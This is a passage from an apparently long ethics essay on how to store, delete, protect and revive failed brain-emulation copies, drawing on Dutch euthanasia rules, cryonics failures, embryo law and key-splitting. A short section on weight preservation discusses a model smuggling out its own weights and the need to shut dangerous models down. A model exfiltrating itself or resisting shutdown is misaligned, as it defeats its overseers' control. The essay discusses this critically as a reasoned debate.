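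Dutch euthanasia practice only partly supports letting a variant refuse suspension and choose deletion. If a patient turns down a reasonable alternative, his doctor may be unable to grant euthanasia for the time being. However, the regional euthanasia review committees (RTE) make an exception for palliative sedation, in which doctors lower a dying patient's consciousness to relieve his symptoms. He may refuse it, for instance because he does not want to lose consciousness, and still receive euthanasia. Sedation is probably the closest thing in medicine to suspension. But a patient offered sedation is dying anyway, whereas a suspended variant might recover, so the variant gives up more by refusing.

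The variant could also argue that it is refusing treatment, not asking for euthanasia. According to the RTE's *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, patients are entitled to refuse care. Someone who refuses a ventilator does not have to prove unbearable suffering, because he is only asking doctors to stop doing something to him. Storage is also something other people do to the variant, for as long as they keep the file. If the comparison holds, a competent variant can refuse storage without meeting the euthanasia criteria.

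Deletion differs from switching off a ventilator, because a doctor who does that lets an illness take its course, whereas a file does not erase itself. But if a custodian merely stopped looking after the file, it might stay readable for years with nobody guarding it, which is what the variant wanted to avoid, so the custodian can respect the refusal only by erasing the file.

A competent mind's refusal of storage seems a better justification for deleting a halted variant than relief from suffering. It applies only if that mind actually refused, so the laboratory can't refuse on behalf of a variant that never mentioned storage.

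### Patients who cannot ask

Some failed variants could never have refused deletion, because the edit destroyed their ability to understand the question. Doctors and animal researchers already have rules for ending a life without a request.

In the Netherlands, ending the life of a child under twelve falls outside the euthanasia act. Verhagen and Sauer (2005), in *The Groningen Protocol*, described how often doctors face such decisions. About 1,000 of the 200,000 children born there each year died before their first birthday, and about 600 of those deaths followed a medical decision about the end of life. The protocol, which dates from 2002, is a set of conditions for euthanasia in newborns. DRZE's *The Groningen Protocol* lists five:

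- The diagnosis and prognosis are certain.
- The suffering is hopeless and unbearable.
- At least one independent doctor confirms the diagnosis, the prognosis and the suffering.
- Both parents give informed consent.
- The doctors follow accepted medical standards.

Doctors must also explain how they reached and carried out the decision, according to *Why the Groningen Protocol Should Be Rejected*. BioEdge's *"Groningen protocol" for euthanasing infants published in NEJM* reports that doctors had notified prosecutors of 22 cases in seven years. All involved severe spina bifida, and prosecutors charged none of the doctors.

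Independent confirmation and good records would be at least as useful for variants as for newborns, because the people in charge of a failed variant also caused its condition. It would be much harder to be certain, though. Doctors can compare a newborn with earlier patients who had the same condition, but a new kind of edit may have produced only one patient. A newborn's doctors also need to rule out only treatments that could arrive in time for that child, whereas a laboratory would have to rule out a repair even a hundred years from now, because the variant can wait.

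No one is well placed to consent for a variant as parents do for a newborn. The laboratory made the variant, but it has money and a reputation at stake. The base had the same childhood as the variant and is more like its twin than its parent. Parents decide for a newborn because it has never had considered wishes of its own, but even a ruined variant was once an adult who may have left instructions.

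Article 17 of the European Union's Directive 2010/63 sometimes requires a laboratory to kill an animal at the end of a procedure. A veterinarian or another competent person decides whether to keep the animal alive. If it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm, the laboratory must kill it and does not need anyone's consent.

The rule stops a laboratory from leaving an animal in pain because the staff are busy or want more data. Failed variants would need the same protection, but a duty to halt them would provide it. A laboratory could keep a variant halted until somebody finds a cure, which it can't do with a rat. The variant is unlikely to remain in pain while halted, so the reason for killing it no longer applies.

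The reference to lasting harm should not apply to human variants either. An edit might leave a variant unable to recognise faces but otherwise content, and nobody would kill a person for that. A duty to kill is easier to accept for animals if, as many people believe, a painless death harms an animal less than it harms a person. That belief might apply to an edited mouse emulation, but not to a variant with an adult human mind.

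### Whose request counts

A custodian may know what the volunteer wanted before the scan, what the base wants now, and what the variant wanted before the halt. These wishes can easily conflict.

The volunteer's instructions are the variant's own earlier wishes, or at least the variant remembers them that way. Dutch law similarly allows a doctor to treat a patient's written request for euthanasia as her request if she wrote it while competent and can no longer express her will. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor who had ended the life of a woman with severe dementia had committed no offence, although she could no longer confirm what she had written (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

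Only what the base said before the engineers made the copy is also part of the variant's past. After that, the base is a different person who knows the variant extremely well. Its opinion is good evidence of what the variant would want, but it can't make the request for the variant. The Dutch rule against requests by representatives makes sense here because the base has its own interests. It might want the variant erased for its own peace of mind, because it hates the thought of a terrified copy with all its memories and secrets sitting in an archive.

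The variant's own request is the most direct evidence, but also the easiest to corrupt. The six-month variant's edit causes dread, which gives it a reason to want to die. Another edit might leave a variant comfortable but remove its attachment to life, so that it doesn't object to deletion. A third might make a variant so compliant that it agrees to whatever the staff suggest. The RTE do not count a request as voluntary if it arises from a disorder that affects the patient's mental capacity. By that standard, the six-month variant may have made a valid request, but the indifferent one probably hasn't, and the compliant one hasn't.

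An independent interviewer could test for compliance by suggesting storage in one conversation and deletion in another. If the variant agrees to both, neither answer is strong evidence of what it wants. Requiring the base to endorse the request could be too strict, because the base has never felt the dread, and people who have never been in severe pain are poor judges of how much it matters to escape it. The interviewer would also need to know about every interview, because a laboratory could question fifty copies of the variant and report only the one that agreed.

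A badly distressed variant, such as the memory variant, would have to be calm to answer competently when asked whether it wants to be deleted. But if the engineers could calm it without turning it into somebody else, they would have found a treatment for its distress, and it would have much less reason to ask for deletion.

When the wishes conflict and the case is doubtful, the custodian should prefer the choice that can be reversed.

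| Situation | What the custodian should do |
|---|---|
| The volunteer asked for storage, but the competent variant asked for deletion | Follow the variant's request after independent review, because people can change their minds |
| The volunteer asked for deletion, but the variant begged to live | Keep the variant, even if its competence is doubtful |
| The volunteer asked for deletion, and the variant was too distressed to answer | Follow the volunteer's instructions after independent review |
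| The base wants deletion, and neither the volunteer nor the variant left any instructions | Keep the variant |

Dutch doctors would handle a plea to live a little differently. If a patient objects while he can still express his will on the matter, the RTE treat this as withdrawing his directive. If he objects after losing that ability, the directive remains valid, but the doctor must consider whether the objection shows that he is not in the situation he had feared. The custodian can give a variant the benefit of the doubt more readily, because a variant does not suffer in storage, whereas a patient given the same benefit may go on suffering.

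### An advance directive for variants

Instructions written before the scan could settle many of these cases if they were specific enough. The RTE advise patients to describe the actual circumstances in which they would want to die. They usually give more weight to a patient's own words than to a printed form. The doctor may look beyond the literal wording to what the patient meant, but a serious ambiguity or contradiction can make the document unusable. A volunteer might write:

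> If an edit leaves a copy of me in distress, stop running it at once. Keep the copy for up to twenty years while people who do not work for the laboratory look for a repair. Do not run it just to see how it feels. If it told you what it wanted before you stopped it, and it understood the question, do as it asked, even if that contradicts this letter. Otherwise, if nobody has found a repair after twenty years, erase it, with every backup and anything you could use to recreate it. Erase it sooner if you can no longer keep it safe. If the copy is impaired but not unhappy, do not erase it for my sake. I would find endless panic unbearable, and I would rather lose the chance of a cure than risk a stranger running me in that state.

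The last sentence would help a custodian with cases the volunteer did not foresee. For example, if storage became almost perfectly secure, her reason for the twenty-year limit would be much weaker, and the custodian should probably wait. Another volunteer might care more about survival and ask for storage with no time limit, whatever the risk.

Dutch directives do not expire, but an old one leaves more doubt about what the patient wants now. With emulations, the engineers could easily remedy this by explaining to the base the risks of each new edit and asking it to confirm or change the directive just before they copied it. Every variant would then wake with a recent memory of agreeing to the terms.

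One directive might cover dozens of failed variants, which makes it dangerously easy to delete them all without assessing each one. When two people who are close ask to die together, the RTE require a different consultant for each, so that each request gets its own assessment. Variants covered by the same directive should also be assessed separately, because one may be in endless panic and another merely confused.

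The directive should also name somebody willing to carry it out. Dutch doctors may refuse to perform euthanasia even when a patient meets every criterion, and the patient can then approach another doctor. A suspended variant can't look for another custodian, so a custodian who objects to deletion should have to hand the decision to someone else.

A directive has the least authority when the edit has changed the variant the most. A volunteer might write in her directive that she could not bear to live without her memories, and an edit might then produce a variant that has lost most of them but spends its days happily listening to music. The variant is in the situation she described but is not suffering from it. Dutch doctors could not perform euthanasia on a patient like that, because they would have to find that the patient was suffering unbearably at the time. The custodian should not delete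 the variant on the basis of the directive either.

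## Keeping an archive of suspended minds

A volunteer who asks a laboratory to keep a distressed copy of her for twenty years is relying on people she may never meet. The staff who ran the experiment will change jobs, the computers will wear out, and the company may close. Somebody has to look after the snapshot throughout, and the variant can't remind them while it is suspended.

### What a custodian has to do

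The custodian's most basic job is to keep the data intact. Storage devices fail, and they sometimes change a digit without reporting an error. A custodian can hold copies at several sites, recompute their checksums every month or so, and replace any copy that no longer matches. This works only while at least one good copy survives, so it would be negligent to leave the files unchecked for thirty years.

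Intact data is useless without a program that can run it, and software tends to go out of date faster than disks wear out. The custodian would need the original program, its operating system, and either the old processors or a program that imitates them exactly. Every few years an engineer should check that it all still works, for example by running a small artificial network, far too simple to feel anything, and comparing its output with the correct output the laboratory recorded at the start. To check the variant itself, she could repeat the comparison of two successive timesteps described earlier.

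The custodian also has to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from running or copying the suspended minds without authorisation. If an engineer ran the memory variant for five minutes to see what went wrong, it would panic again for that whole time.

At fixed intervals, perhaps every five years, reviewers should ask whether a repair has become possible, whether the storage is still secure, and whether the variant's instructions now call for something different. They can read research on similar edits and examine the snapshot as data, but they shouldn't wake the variant to ask how it is.

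The custodian may stop operating while the snapshot is still intact, so it needs a successor that has agreed in writing to take over. The successor should load the files onto its own machines in advance, without running them, because a bankrupt custodian may have no engineers left to explain how the archive works.

### The bodies at Chatsworth

Cryonics organisations have already tried to store people indefinitely, and most of the early attempts failed. Perry (1992), in the magazine of the cryonics organisation Alcor, traced what happened to each body.

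The worst case was at the Cryonics Society of California. In May 1970 Robert Nelson, who ran the society, lowered a capsule containing four bodies into an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. Liquid nitrogen boils away, so somebody had to keep refilling the capsule. Nelson later told a court that he had maintained it for another year and a half although the relatives were no longer paying. Perry infers that he then quietly let the four bodies thaw, by about the end of 1971. A second capsule, with three more bodies, had gone without nitrogen for "a long interval" before anyone noticed in about 1974. Nelson gave up on the last two bodies in April 1979, bringing the total lost to nine.

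According to *A History of Cryonics*, Nelson had taken most of these patients as charity cases or on a pay-as-you-go basis. The public learned of the failure only in 1979, when a lawyer for some of the relatives led journalists to the vault. By then the first four bodies had probably been lost for more than seven years. An outside inspector with a key to the vault would have discovered the failure much sooner.

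Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle* reported that relatives of three of the dead sued Nelson and the mortician Joseph Klockgether after paying a total of $31,294. The court ordered the two men to pay nearly a million dollars. Klockgether's insurer paid $400,000, but Nelson, who had no insurance and little money, paid only about $18,000 in legal fees. Suing a broke custodian achieves little, so a laboratory should insist that custodians have insurance before it gives them a variant.

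Chatsworth was an extreme case, but Perry counts 16 failures among the 17 freezings documented up to 1973. The exception was James Bedford, whom Nelson's group froze in 1967 and promptly handed to his relatives. Bedford's son moved the body from one site to another for years until Alcor took it over. Inside Science reports that a visual check in 1991 found no obvious deterioration, and that Alcor had set no date for another examination as of around the fiftieth anniversary of Bedford's death.

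Custodians of a frozen body have a reasonable excuse for not checking on it, because opening the container can damage the body. Nicholas DeBlasio, a New York policeman, kept the bodies of his wife and another woman in a capsule with no gauge for the temperature or nitrogen level. He had to open the lid to check them, and he also wanted to see his wife. In 1978 somebody broke the ice on the lid with a hammer or something similar and caused a leak. After more trouble of this kind, both bodies partly thawed and decomposed. Mike Darwin, who helped to remove them, said that they were lost "not because of lack of money, but because of lack of sense". A custodian who woke a panicking variant to check on it would be making much the same mistake, with less excuse, because a checksum can verify the stored file without waking the variant.

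Perry concludes that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after the frozen. The conclusion is convenient for him because he works for Alcor, whose members have made such arrangements, but his point about motives is sensible. An archive of variants could give some board seats to scanned volunteers whose own copies might end up in storage.

A snapshot can survive neglect that would ruin a body, so the comparison with cryonics is too gloomy in one way. A body thaws soon after the nitrogen runs out and can't be copied, while a forgotten disk may stay readable for years and a custodian can keep copies in several countries. But someone could steal a readable snapshot, run it and make the variant suffer, which nobody could have done with the Chatsworth bodies. An abandoned snapshot might therefore be worse for the variant if it is still readable than if it has decayed.

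### Who should pay

Cryonics organisations now try to collect the money in advance, usually through life insurance. In a 2018 letter to *Cryonics*, an adviser whose clients buy these policies recommended cover of $440,000 for a whole body and $200,000 for a head, twice Alcor's minimums. The adviser isn't neutral, but a policy bought at thirty may well be too small by the time its owner dies at ninety. According to its published prices from around 2018, Alcor put $115,000 of the whole-body fee into a separate trust, which invests the money and pays for storage out of the returns. If the trust earned 2 per cent a year after inflation, it would provide $2,300 a year indefinitely. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan has long charged much less, from $28,000 in total.

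The same method would work for variants. The sum needed is the yearly cost divided by the rate of return:

**Endowment = yearly cost ÷ yearly return after inflation**

With a 2 per cent return and the storage prices assumed earlier, the results are:

| How the custodian stores the variant | Yearly cost | Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| As a 1 per cent difference from the base | $55 | $2,750 |
| As a complete 100 TB snapshot | $5,000 | $250,000 |
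| As a complete 3 PB snapshot | $150,000 | $7.5 million |

These figures cover one copy and exclude staff. If a reviewer spent one day a year on each variant and charged $600, the endowment would have to grow by $30,000. For a variant stored as a difference, review would therefore cost about ten times as much as storage. Falling hardware prices would do little to reduce the cost of review.

Shared storage also makes it hard to divide costs. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* describes a storage vessel that can hold four whole bodies and five heads, or 45 heads and no bodies, which makes it hard to decide what each patient should pay. Variants stored as differences from a base record all depend on that record. With 1,000 variants, each costs $50 a year for its own file and $5 for its share of the base. If the money for 990 of them ran out and the custodian removed them, each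 of the remaining ten would need $500 a year for the base, and an endowment of $2,750 would last about five years. The laboratory should therefore fund the base record separately, as though only one variant depended on it.

The laboratory should pay for the archive, because it made the variant and damaged it. It should pay before it makes the edit, since an experiment that goes badly may also bankrupt it. Suppose one edit in ten fails and each failure costs $280,000 for a complete snapshot and a yearly review. The laboratory would then have to set aside an average of $28,000 for every edit it tried, which would give the engineers a financial reason to try fewer reckless edits.

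Others besides the variant's creator may have to help pay for its storage. If several failures happen at once, the deposits may be too small, and a common fund paid for by all such laboratories would have to cover the rest. A company that sells the memory edit after forty failures has also profited from those forty variants, so it should contribute even if another firm ran the experiments. The volunteer shouldn't have to pay, because they agreed to the copying but didn't botch the edit, and it would be perverse to charge a repaired variant for its own storage.

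Paying for storage also shouldn't give anybody the right to end it. In 1983 the relatives of Samuel Berkowitz, who were paying to keep him frozen in California, began to lose interest or run short of money. According to Perry, they turned down an offer to keep his head frozen for free, and had him thawed and buried. A laboratory that no longer wants to pay for storage should have to accept any competent custodian's offer to take the variant.

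### Frozen embryos

Fertility clinics store far more material than cryonics organisations do, under much more detailed rules. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act requires consent from both people whose egg and sperm created an embryo. Since July 2022 they have been able to store embryos for their own treatment for up to 55 years, but they must renew their consent every ten years. If they don't, the clinic must remove the embryos from storage after a grace period and let them perish. If one of the two withdraws consent, the clinic can keep the embryos for up to a year while the two try to agree.

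When an earlier five-year storage limit took effect on 1 August 1996, British clinics destroyed about 3,300 embryos, many of them because the couples had not answered letters.

The United States has no national time limit on storing frozen embryos and no complete register of them. Hoffman and colleagues counted 396,526 in American clinics in 2002, and common estimates now exceed a million. Estimates of the share that are abandoned range from a few per cent at some clinics to around a fifth at others, partly because clinics disagree about how long an owner can go without replying before the embryos count as abandoned. If 5 per cent of a million embryos were abandoned, that would be 50,000.

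In 2013 the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that a clinic could treat embryos as abandoned after five years without contact, if it had tried hard to reach the owners and had no written instructions from them. The clinic could then discard the embryos, but could not give them to another couple or use them for research. A similar rule would make sense for variants, so that a custodian who lost touch with everyone who knew a variant would not gain the right to experiment on it.

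The Alabama case *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* arose after a hospital patient wandered through an unsecured door into a clinic's storage room in 2020, picked up several frozen embryos, burned a hand on the cold and dropped them. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that the parents could sue under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor, because that law covered embryos outside the womb. Several clinics stopped offering fertility treatment. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the legislature protected people who provide or receive the treatment from civil and criminal liability for the loss of an embryo, but did not say whether a frozen embryo is a child.

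Neither the ruling nor the new law would be a good model for variants. If custodians faced financial ruin whenever a disk failed, hardly anyone would take on the role, and laboratories would have nobody to store their failed variants. But complete immunity would give custodians little reason to secure the archive. Compulsory insurance seems better, because an insurer would inspect the archive's security before agreeing to cover it.

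The comparison with embryos fails on consent. The British rules protect the wishes of the people a frozen embryo came from, because the embryo has never wanted anything. A variant's own wishes matter most, but it can't renew its consent every ten years while it is suspended, and it might panic if woken to sign a form. A missed renewal is therefore no evidence that it has changed its mind, and the default should be the reverse of the British one. If nobody answers the custodian's letters, the custodian should keep the variant unless its own instructions say otherwise.

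### What a thief could do

A thief can run a stolen snapshot on as many machines as he can afford. If he runs the memory variant on 1,000 machines for a year without repairing it, he creates a thousand years of panic. The original file would still be in the archive, so the custodian might never learn of the theft.

This lowers the chance of theft at which storage becomes a bad bet. In the earlier calculation about refusing storage, the limit was 1.4 per cent for a thief who ran one copy for ten years. If he ran 100 copies, it would fall to about 0.014 per cent, or one chance in 7,400. The lower limit could apply even if a hundred copies of the same panic are no worse than one, because the thief could give each copy different things to see and hear, and their experiences would soon differ.

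Someone might steal a variant for its professional skills or its memories of the volunteer's private life. Hanson expects that some emulations would let anyone copy and run them, but that most would fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, mentions the danger of having one's mind run on a system controlled by somebody with other interests. It suggests that this might worry people more if they believe the emulation would really be them. A volunteer who thinks of her variants as other people may therefore be careless about their security, which is another reason not to leave the terms entirely to her.

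Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, discuss security in terms of the danger to society, especially to relations between states. They think much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, but is more likely to be destabilising if that time is easy to steal.

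A stolen variant can suffer only if the thief runs it, which takes processing time as well as the file. While human emulations are expensive to run, few thieves could run many of them. But a thief can keep the file until computers become cheaper, so a theft that causes no suffering at first may cause a great deal a decade later. Custodians therefore have to consider what thieves could run on future computers when deciding how to secure the archive.

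Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, assuming that people can secure the computers that run emulations. If those computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, they think openness may be more dangerous. Open software would help a custodian because engineers could still learn how to load an old snapshot fifty years from now, but a thief could use the same software to run a stolen one. The best compromise is probably to publish the program and guard the snapshots, since many people will need the program and hardly anyone needs the snapshots. The custodian could keep the snapshots on devices with no network connection, so that a thief would have to enter the building, though the Alabama case suggests that this may not be difficult.

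### Dividing the key

Encryption turns the snapshot into what looks like random noise, and only someone with the key can turn it back. The custodian can then keep many copies without much worry. But a thief who steals the key can open any copy he finds, and if the custodian loses the only key, nobody can open any of them.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way round this in 1979. The custodian treats the key as a height on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a random straight line through it, and gives each of five people a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it could cross the axis at any height. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the key. With a parabola instead of a line, it takes three points to reveal the key, and two reveal nothing.

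Suppose that each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance over a century of letting a thief copy what they hold and a separate 10 per cent chance of losing it, and that one holder's mistakes don't affect another's. These figures are invented for comparison.

| Who holds the key | Chance that a thief gets it | Chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Five custodians, each with the whole key | 41% | 0.001% |
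| Five custodians with shares, all five needed | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five custodians with shares, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Giving every custodian the whole key almost guarantees that it will survive, but makes a leak four times as likely as with one custodian. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it, reduces the risks of loss and leakage to less than a tenth of those with one custodian. This benefit disappears if all the holders use the same faulty software, or if one company buys three of the holders.

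Divided keys also make deletion easier. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, the remaining two can't reconstruct the key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including backups that nobody remembers making. This is effectively deletion, so a custodian should require the same independent review as for erasing the files. Three holders could also delete the variant by carelessly losing their shares. But if anyone once assembled the key and secretly kept it, destroying the shares wouldn't delete the variant, and nobody can prove that this hasn't happened.

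A thief who already has the encrypted file could also wait for somebody to find a flaw in the encryption. The custodian can re-encrypt its own copies with a better method, but not the thief's.

Encryption also offers little protection once somebody runs the variant. An ordinary computer has to decrypt the variant's state to compute the next step, and whoever controls the computer could copy it then. Sandberg has suggested encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Cryptographers can describe programs that would run a mind without revealing its state to the computer's owner, but known methods are far too slow. Even such a program wouldn't stop the owner from restoring the mind to an earlier state and running it again. An archived variant may therefore be at greatest risk when a well-meaning team opens the file to repair it.

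### One protector or several

Most proposals for protecting emulations rely on a public authority with power over laboratories. Chomanski thinks this only shifts the emulations' dependence from the laboratory to the authority. On his account, one person is vulnerable to another when she needs something that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. An emulation that depends on one laboratory is extremely vulnerable in this sense, and it would remain so if it depended on one government agency instead.

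He illustrates this with a genie who offers Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's moods and personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everybody reliably acts justly, but clearly not in a world of sadists. In our world, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing the device, and the people who would have to stop him are morally no better than he is.

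Chomanski is doubtful about the obvious ways to protect emulations. He worries that powerful interests might capture a licensing body. He cites several studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and he sees little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect their subjects. He proposes instead that emulations who earn money should be able to buy protection from competing agencies, and to switch if an agency treats them badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

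A suspended variant can't do any of this, because it has no income and can't notice that its protector is failing. Chomanski admits that emulated animals pose a similar problem, since they can't sign contracts. He proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He recognizes that this would give those people a financial interest in abuse, and hopes that liability insurers would limit it. The temptation would be greater with archived variants, since somebody could leak a snapshot and then sue over the leak.

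More promisingly, he suggests in a footnote that if emulation preserves a person's identity, people could sign up with a protection agency before being scanned. A volunteer could do this whatever she thinks about identity, and the contract could cover every variant made from her. The agency would then work for someone who can read its reports and dismiss it, at least while she or the base is around.

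The early history of cryonics shows the danger of competition on price when customers can't judge what they are buying. Louis Nisco, one of the four people in the first Chatsworth capsule, ended up with Nelson's group because it offered the lowest storage rates. Steven Mandell's mother moved him there from New York for the same reason. Both bodies thawed. The customers couldn't see inside the capsule, and they weren't the ones who would thaw. A laboratory looking for somewhere to store its failed emulations would be in the same position.

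Competition might also make leaks more likely. If five rival agencies each held a readable copy of the variant, a thief would need to break into only the least secure one. Splitting the decryption key among the agencies removes most of this danger, because each can hold the encrypted file and one share of the key, and none can run the variant alone. This arrangement preserves Chomanski's main point, since the variant no longer depends on one party. If an agency fails its inspections, the others can together issue new shares without it, provided that they never assemble the key on an insecure machine. They must also destroy their old shares, which could still be combined to reconstruct the key.

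A central authority would have to carry out those inspections, make laboratories pay their deposits, and prevent one owner from buying three agencies. Chomanski's doubts about such authorities apply to this one. But an inspector without a share of the key can do much less harm than a single custodian who holds everything.

### Whether to promise never to delete

A laboratory might promise to keep every failed variant for as long as it can, much as Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues against Anthropic's promise. He accepts that the company had good reasons for it, including a precautionary concern for the models' welfare. But he imagines developers discovering, after a model has been in use for some time, that it is extremely good at making biological weapons or improving itself. They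 would need to be able to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. He thinks this is plausible enough that the company shouldn't have committed itself in advance.

In *Model weight preservation*, Saad calls the concern fairly compelling. He considers the reply that an absolute promise would help developers make deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He answers that nobody would believe such a promise, and that one with exceptions for safety would be more credible. A reader of Häggström's post suggested a compromise, in which researchers would study a dangerous model for a limited time at an offline, high-security site and then delete it permanently.

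Most failed variants wouldn't be dangerous. A terrified copy of a volunteer, for example, is no more of a threat than the volunteer. But an edit might produce a brilliant strategist with no sympathy for other people, and the public would have reason to fear keeping such a variant in an archive. Deleting it would be harder to justify than deleting a language model that may feel nothing. The objections to OpenMind's plea of self-defence in the story of Emma would apply here too, so offline storage with a divided key should be tried before deletion.

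The argument applies more widely if the variant is the one in danger. A custodian who has promised never to delete anything would have to keep the memory variant even as thieves were breaking into the archive. So the promise needs an exception, like the one in the volunteer's sample directive, for when neither the custodian nor anyone else can keep the snapshot safe.

Exceptions are easy to abuse, since a laboratory that wants to save money can claim that its security is no longer good enough. People outside the laboratory should decide whether the exception applies, after asking other custodians to take the variant. There may be no time for this in a real emergency, so the key-holders should agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency and explain their decision afterwards.

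### Emptying the archive

Even a well-run archive may eventually hold variants whom nobody has found a way to repair and whose families and laboratories are long gone. Its staff may be tempted to delete them as if they were old records.

Stokes (2015), in *Deletion as second death*, argues that we should hesitate to delete even the social media profiles of the dead. He distinguishes a self, roughly the subject who has experiences, from a person, who also exists in relations with others. The self ends at death. But friends meet one another through their profiles, so he thinks a profile embodies part of the person and helps that person remain someone to whom the living can owe things. He adds an argument from the philosopher Jeffrey Blustein that we remember the dead partly to rescue them from insignificance. Stokes concludes that we have an obligation not to delete such digital remains, although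 other considerations can outweigh it, and that they have a claim to moral regard like that of corpses.

Someone could object that the dead can't be harmed, or that the harm is too small to matter. Stokes also allows that some people want to be forgotten. Even if his argument is right, the comparison with corpses doesn't require keeping a snapshot forever. Burial and cremation are both respectful ways to treat a corpse, and neither preserves the body.

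A suspended variant has a stronger claim than a corpse because it may still have a life ahead of it. If a dead person's profile deserves some protection, it would be strange to give less to a file that could be used to resume the person. Stokes's argument is therefore most useful for what is left after deletion. The six-month variant's friend might want to keep its letters and recordings of its cello playing, which doesn't require a runnable snapshot. A custodian with good reason to delete a variant can keep this material and destroy whatever would allow a replay.

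The memory variant lived for about an hour and met only the staff, so on Stokes's view its social presence would be very slight. That is no reason to delete it sooner, because most of its claim to be kept comes from being a mind that somebody may be able to help.

A shortage of money is a bad reason to empty an archive while another custodian is willing to take the variants. A variant's own instructions are a much better reason to delete it. Perry describes a woman whom Alcor froze in 1990 and who, according to a will found later, didn't want this. Her husband argued in court that she had revoked it, but he lost, and she was buried under a court order in 1994. A custodian who finds a valid refusal in an old file should likewise act on it, even if the variant has been safely stored for decades.

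When there are no instructions and the storage is secure, the custodian has little reason to delete anything. Waiting costs at most a few thousand dollars a year on the lower storage estimates, and the suspended variant feels nothing. The decision is harder if a 3 PB snapshot costs $150,000 a year and no one has come close to a repair after a century. A public fund could save many lives with that money. If the fund stops paying, the custodian should first look for a cheaper way to keep the variant, such as slower storage or fewer copies. If there isn't one, deletion may be permissible, for the same reason that a hospital may limit what it spends on one patient. A custodian that deletes the variant should say that it could not justify the cost, and should not call the deletion merciful.

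## Repairing and reviving an archived variant

Suppose the memory variant has been in an archive for eleven years when an engineer works out why the edit caused panic and designs a repair. She can't just apply the repair and start the variant, because if she has made a mistake, the variant will return to the terror it was in when the operators halted it.

*Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) comes closest to offering a plan for the engineer's situation. It proposes testing methods of reviving frozen people on stored data and small pieces of tissue, to avoid producing a revived person in anguish. She can use part of this approach.

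### From diagnosis to waking

She first copies everything, which Merkle would require before any risky procedure. She then compares the variant's snapshot with the base as it was when the variant was copied from it. Part of the difference is the edit, which the laboratory recorded, and the rest is how the variant changed during the hour it ran. If other variants received the same edit and stayed calm, she can look for how this one differs from them.

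The engineer may mistake an effect of the panic for its cause. The snapshot may show a very high level of stress hormone, but if she resets only that, the variant will be calm until the faulty circuit drives the hormone up again. Merkle gives the example of an electronic gate that has three inputs and fires when any two are on. Someone who never sees the third input on at the same time as either of the others will think the gate has only two. The engineer has a list of every connection, so she won't overlook an input, but she may not be able to tell from the records of one bad hour when that input matters.

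Merkle's remedy is to send in signals deliberately and watch what comes out. The engineer could do this with just the alarm circuit, running it on the inputs it received during the panic and checking that the repaired version settles down. Merkle proposes a similar test for frozen brains, warming isolated cubes of tissue a millimetre across, because a cube that small is neither conscious nor able to feel pain. Nobody knows how large a piece would have to be for either to become possible. A repair that works in the isolated circuit can also fail in the whole variant, since neuromodulators link the circuit to the rest of the brain.

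Merkle proposes testing a revival method for frozen patients without a trial revival. Tiny machines would record the nerve impulses of a terminally ill volunteer, and a computer would build an emulation from the recording. After the volunteer died and was frozen, the computer would build a second emulation from a scan of the brain. It would then compare the two files without running either emulation, and 100 minus the percentage difference would be the method's "revival fidelity".

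This works because Merkle has a record of the mind he wants to restore. The engineer's only record of the variant in good health with its edit in place covers a few minutes before the panic. She could compare the repaired variant with the base, but then a repair that simply replaced the variant with a copy of the base would score highest.

So somebody eventually has to run the repaired variant, briefly and under a stopping rule fixed in advance. The rule might halt the run after two minutes of the variant's own time unless activity in the alarm circuit has fallen by half. Software should apply the rule, because a variant running at a hundred times human speed could panic for more than three minutes of its own time in the two seconds a technician takes to press a button. A short run will show whether the memory variant's panic subsides, but it would miss a fault like the six-month variant's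 dread, which took five months to appear. It would also miss any distress that the monitor doesn't measure and the variant can't express.

If the variant stays calm, the staff can lengthen the runs and tell it what has happened: how long it was in storage, what they changed, and what they would like to do next. From then on it should be able to refuse. But the repair might have caused it to agree. Merkle describes the opposite problem. If a revived patient is asked "How do you feel?" and says he feels terrible and not like himself, the revival may have failed, or he may have said the same before. In *Model weight preservation*, Saad suggests asking AI models whether they would rather have their weights kept exactly or modified, after explaining the arguments in a way that leads them as little as possible. The staff could ask the variant the same question before any further repair.

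### What one rescue does to the other copies

If the engineer starts every attempt from a fresh copy of the archived snapshot, each failure produces a copy that wakes in terror and is still terrified when it stops. Suppose each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of success. She would need 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 attempts on average, four of which would fail. There is a 33 per cent chance that the first five all fail and an 11 per cent chance that the first ten do.

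With a two-minute limit, four failures add up to eight minutes of panic. On the invented scale used earlier, where a day of panic counts as −20 points and a good day as 1, that is about −0.1 points, compared with thousands for a successful repair. The total strongly favors attempting the repair, but all the good days go to the copy that recovers, and the other four experience only two minutes of panic each.

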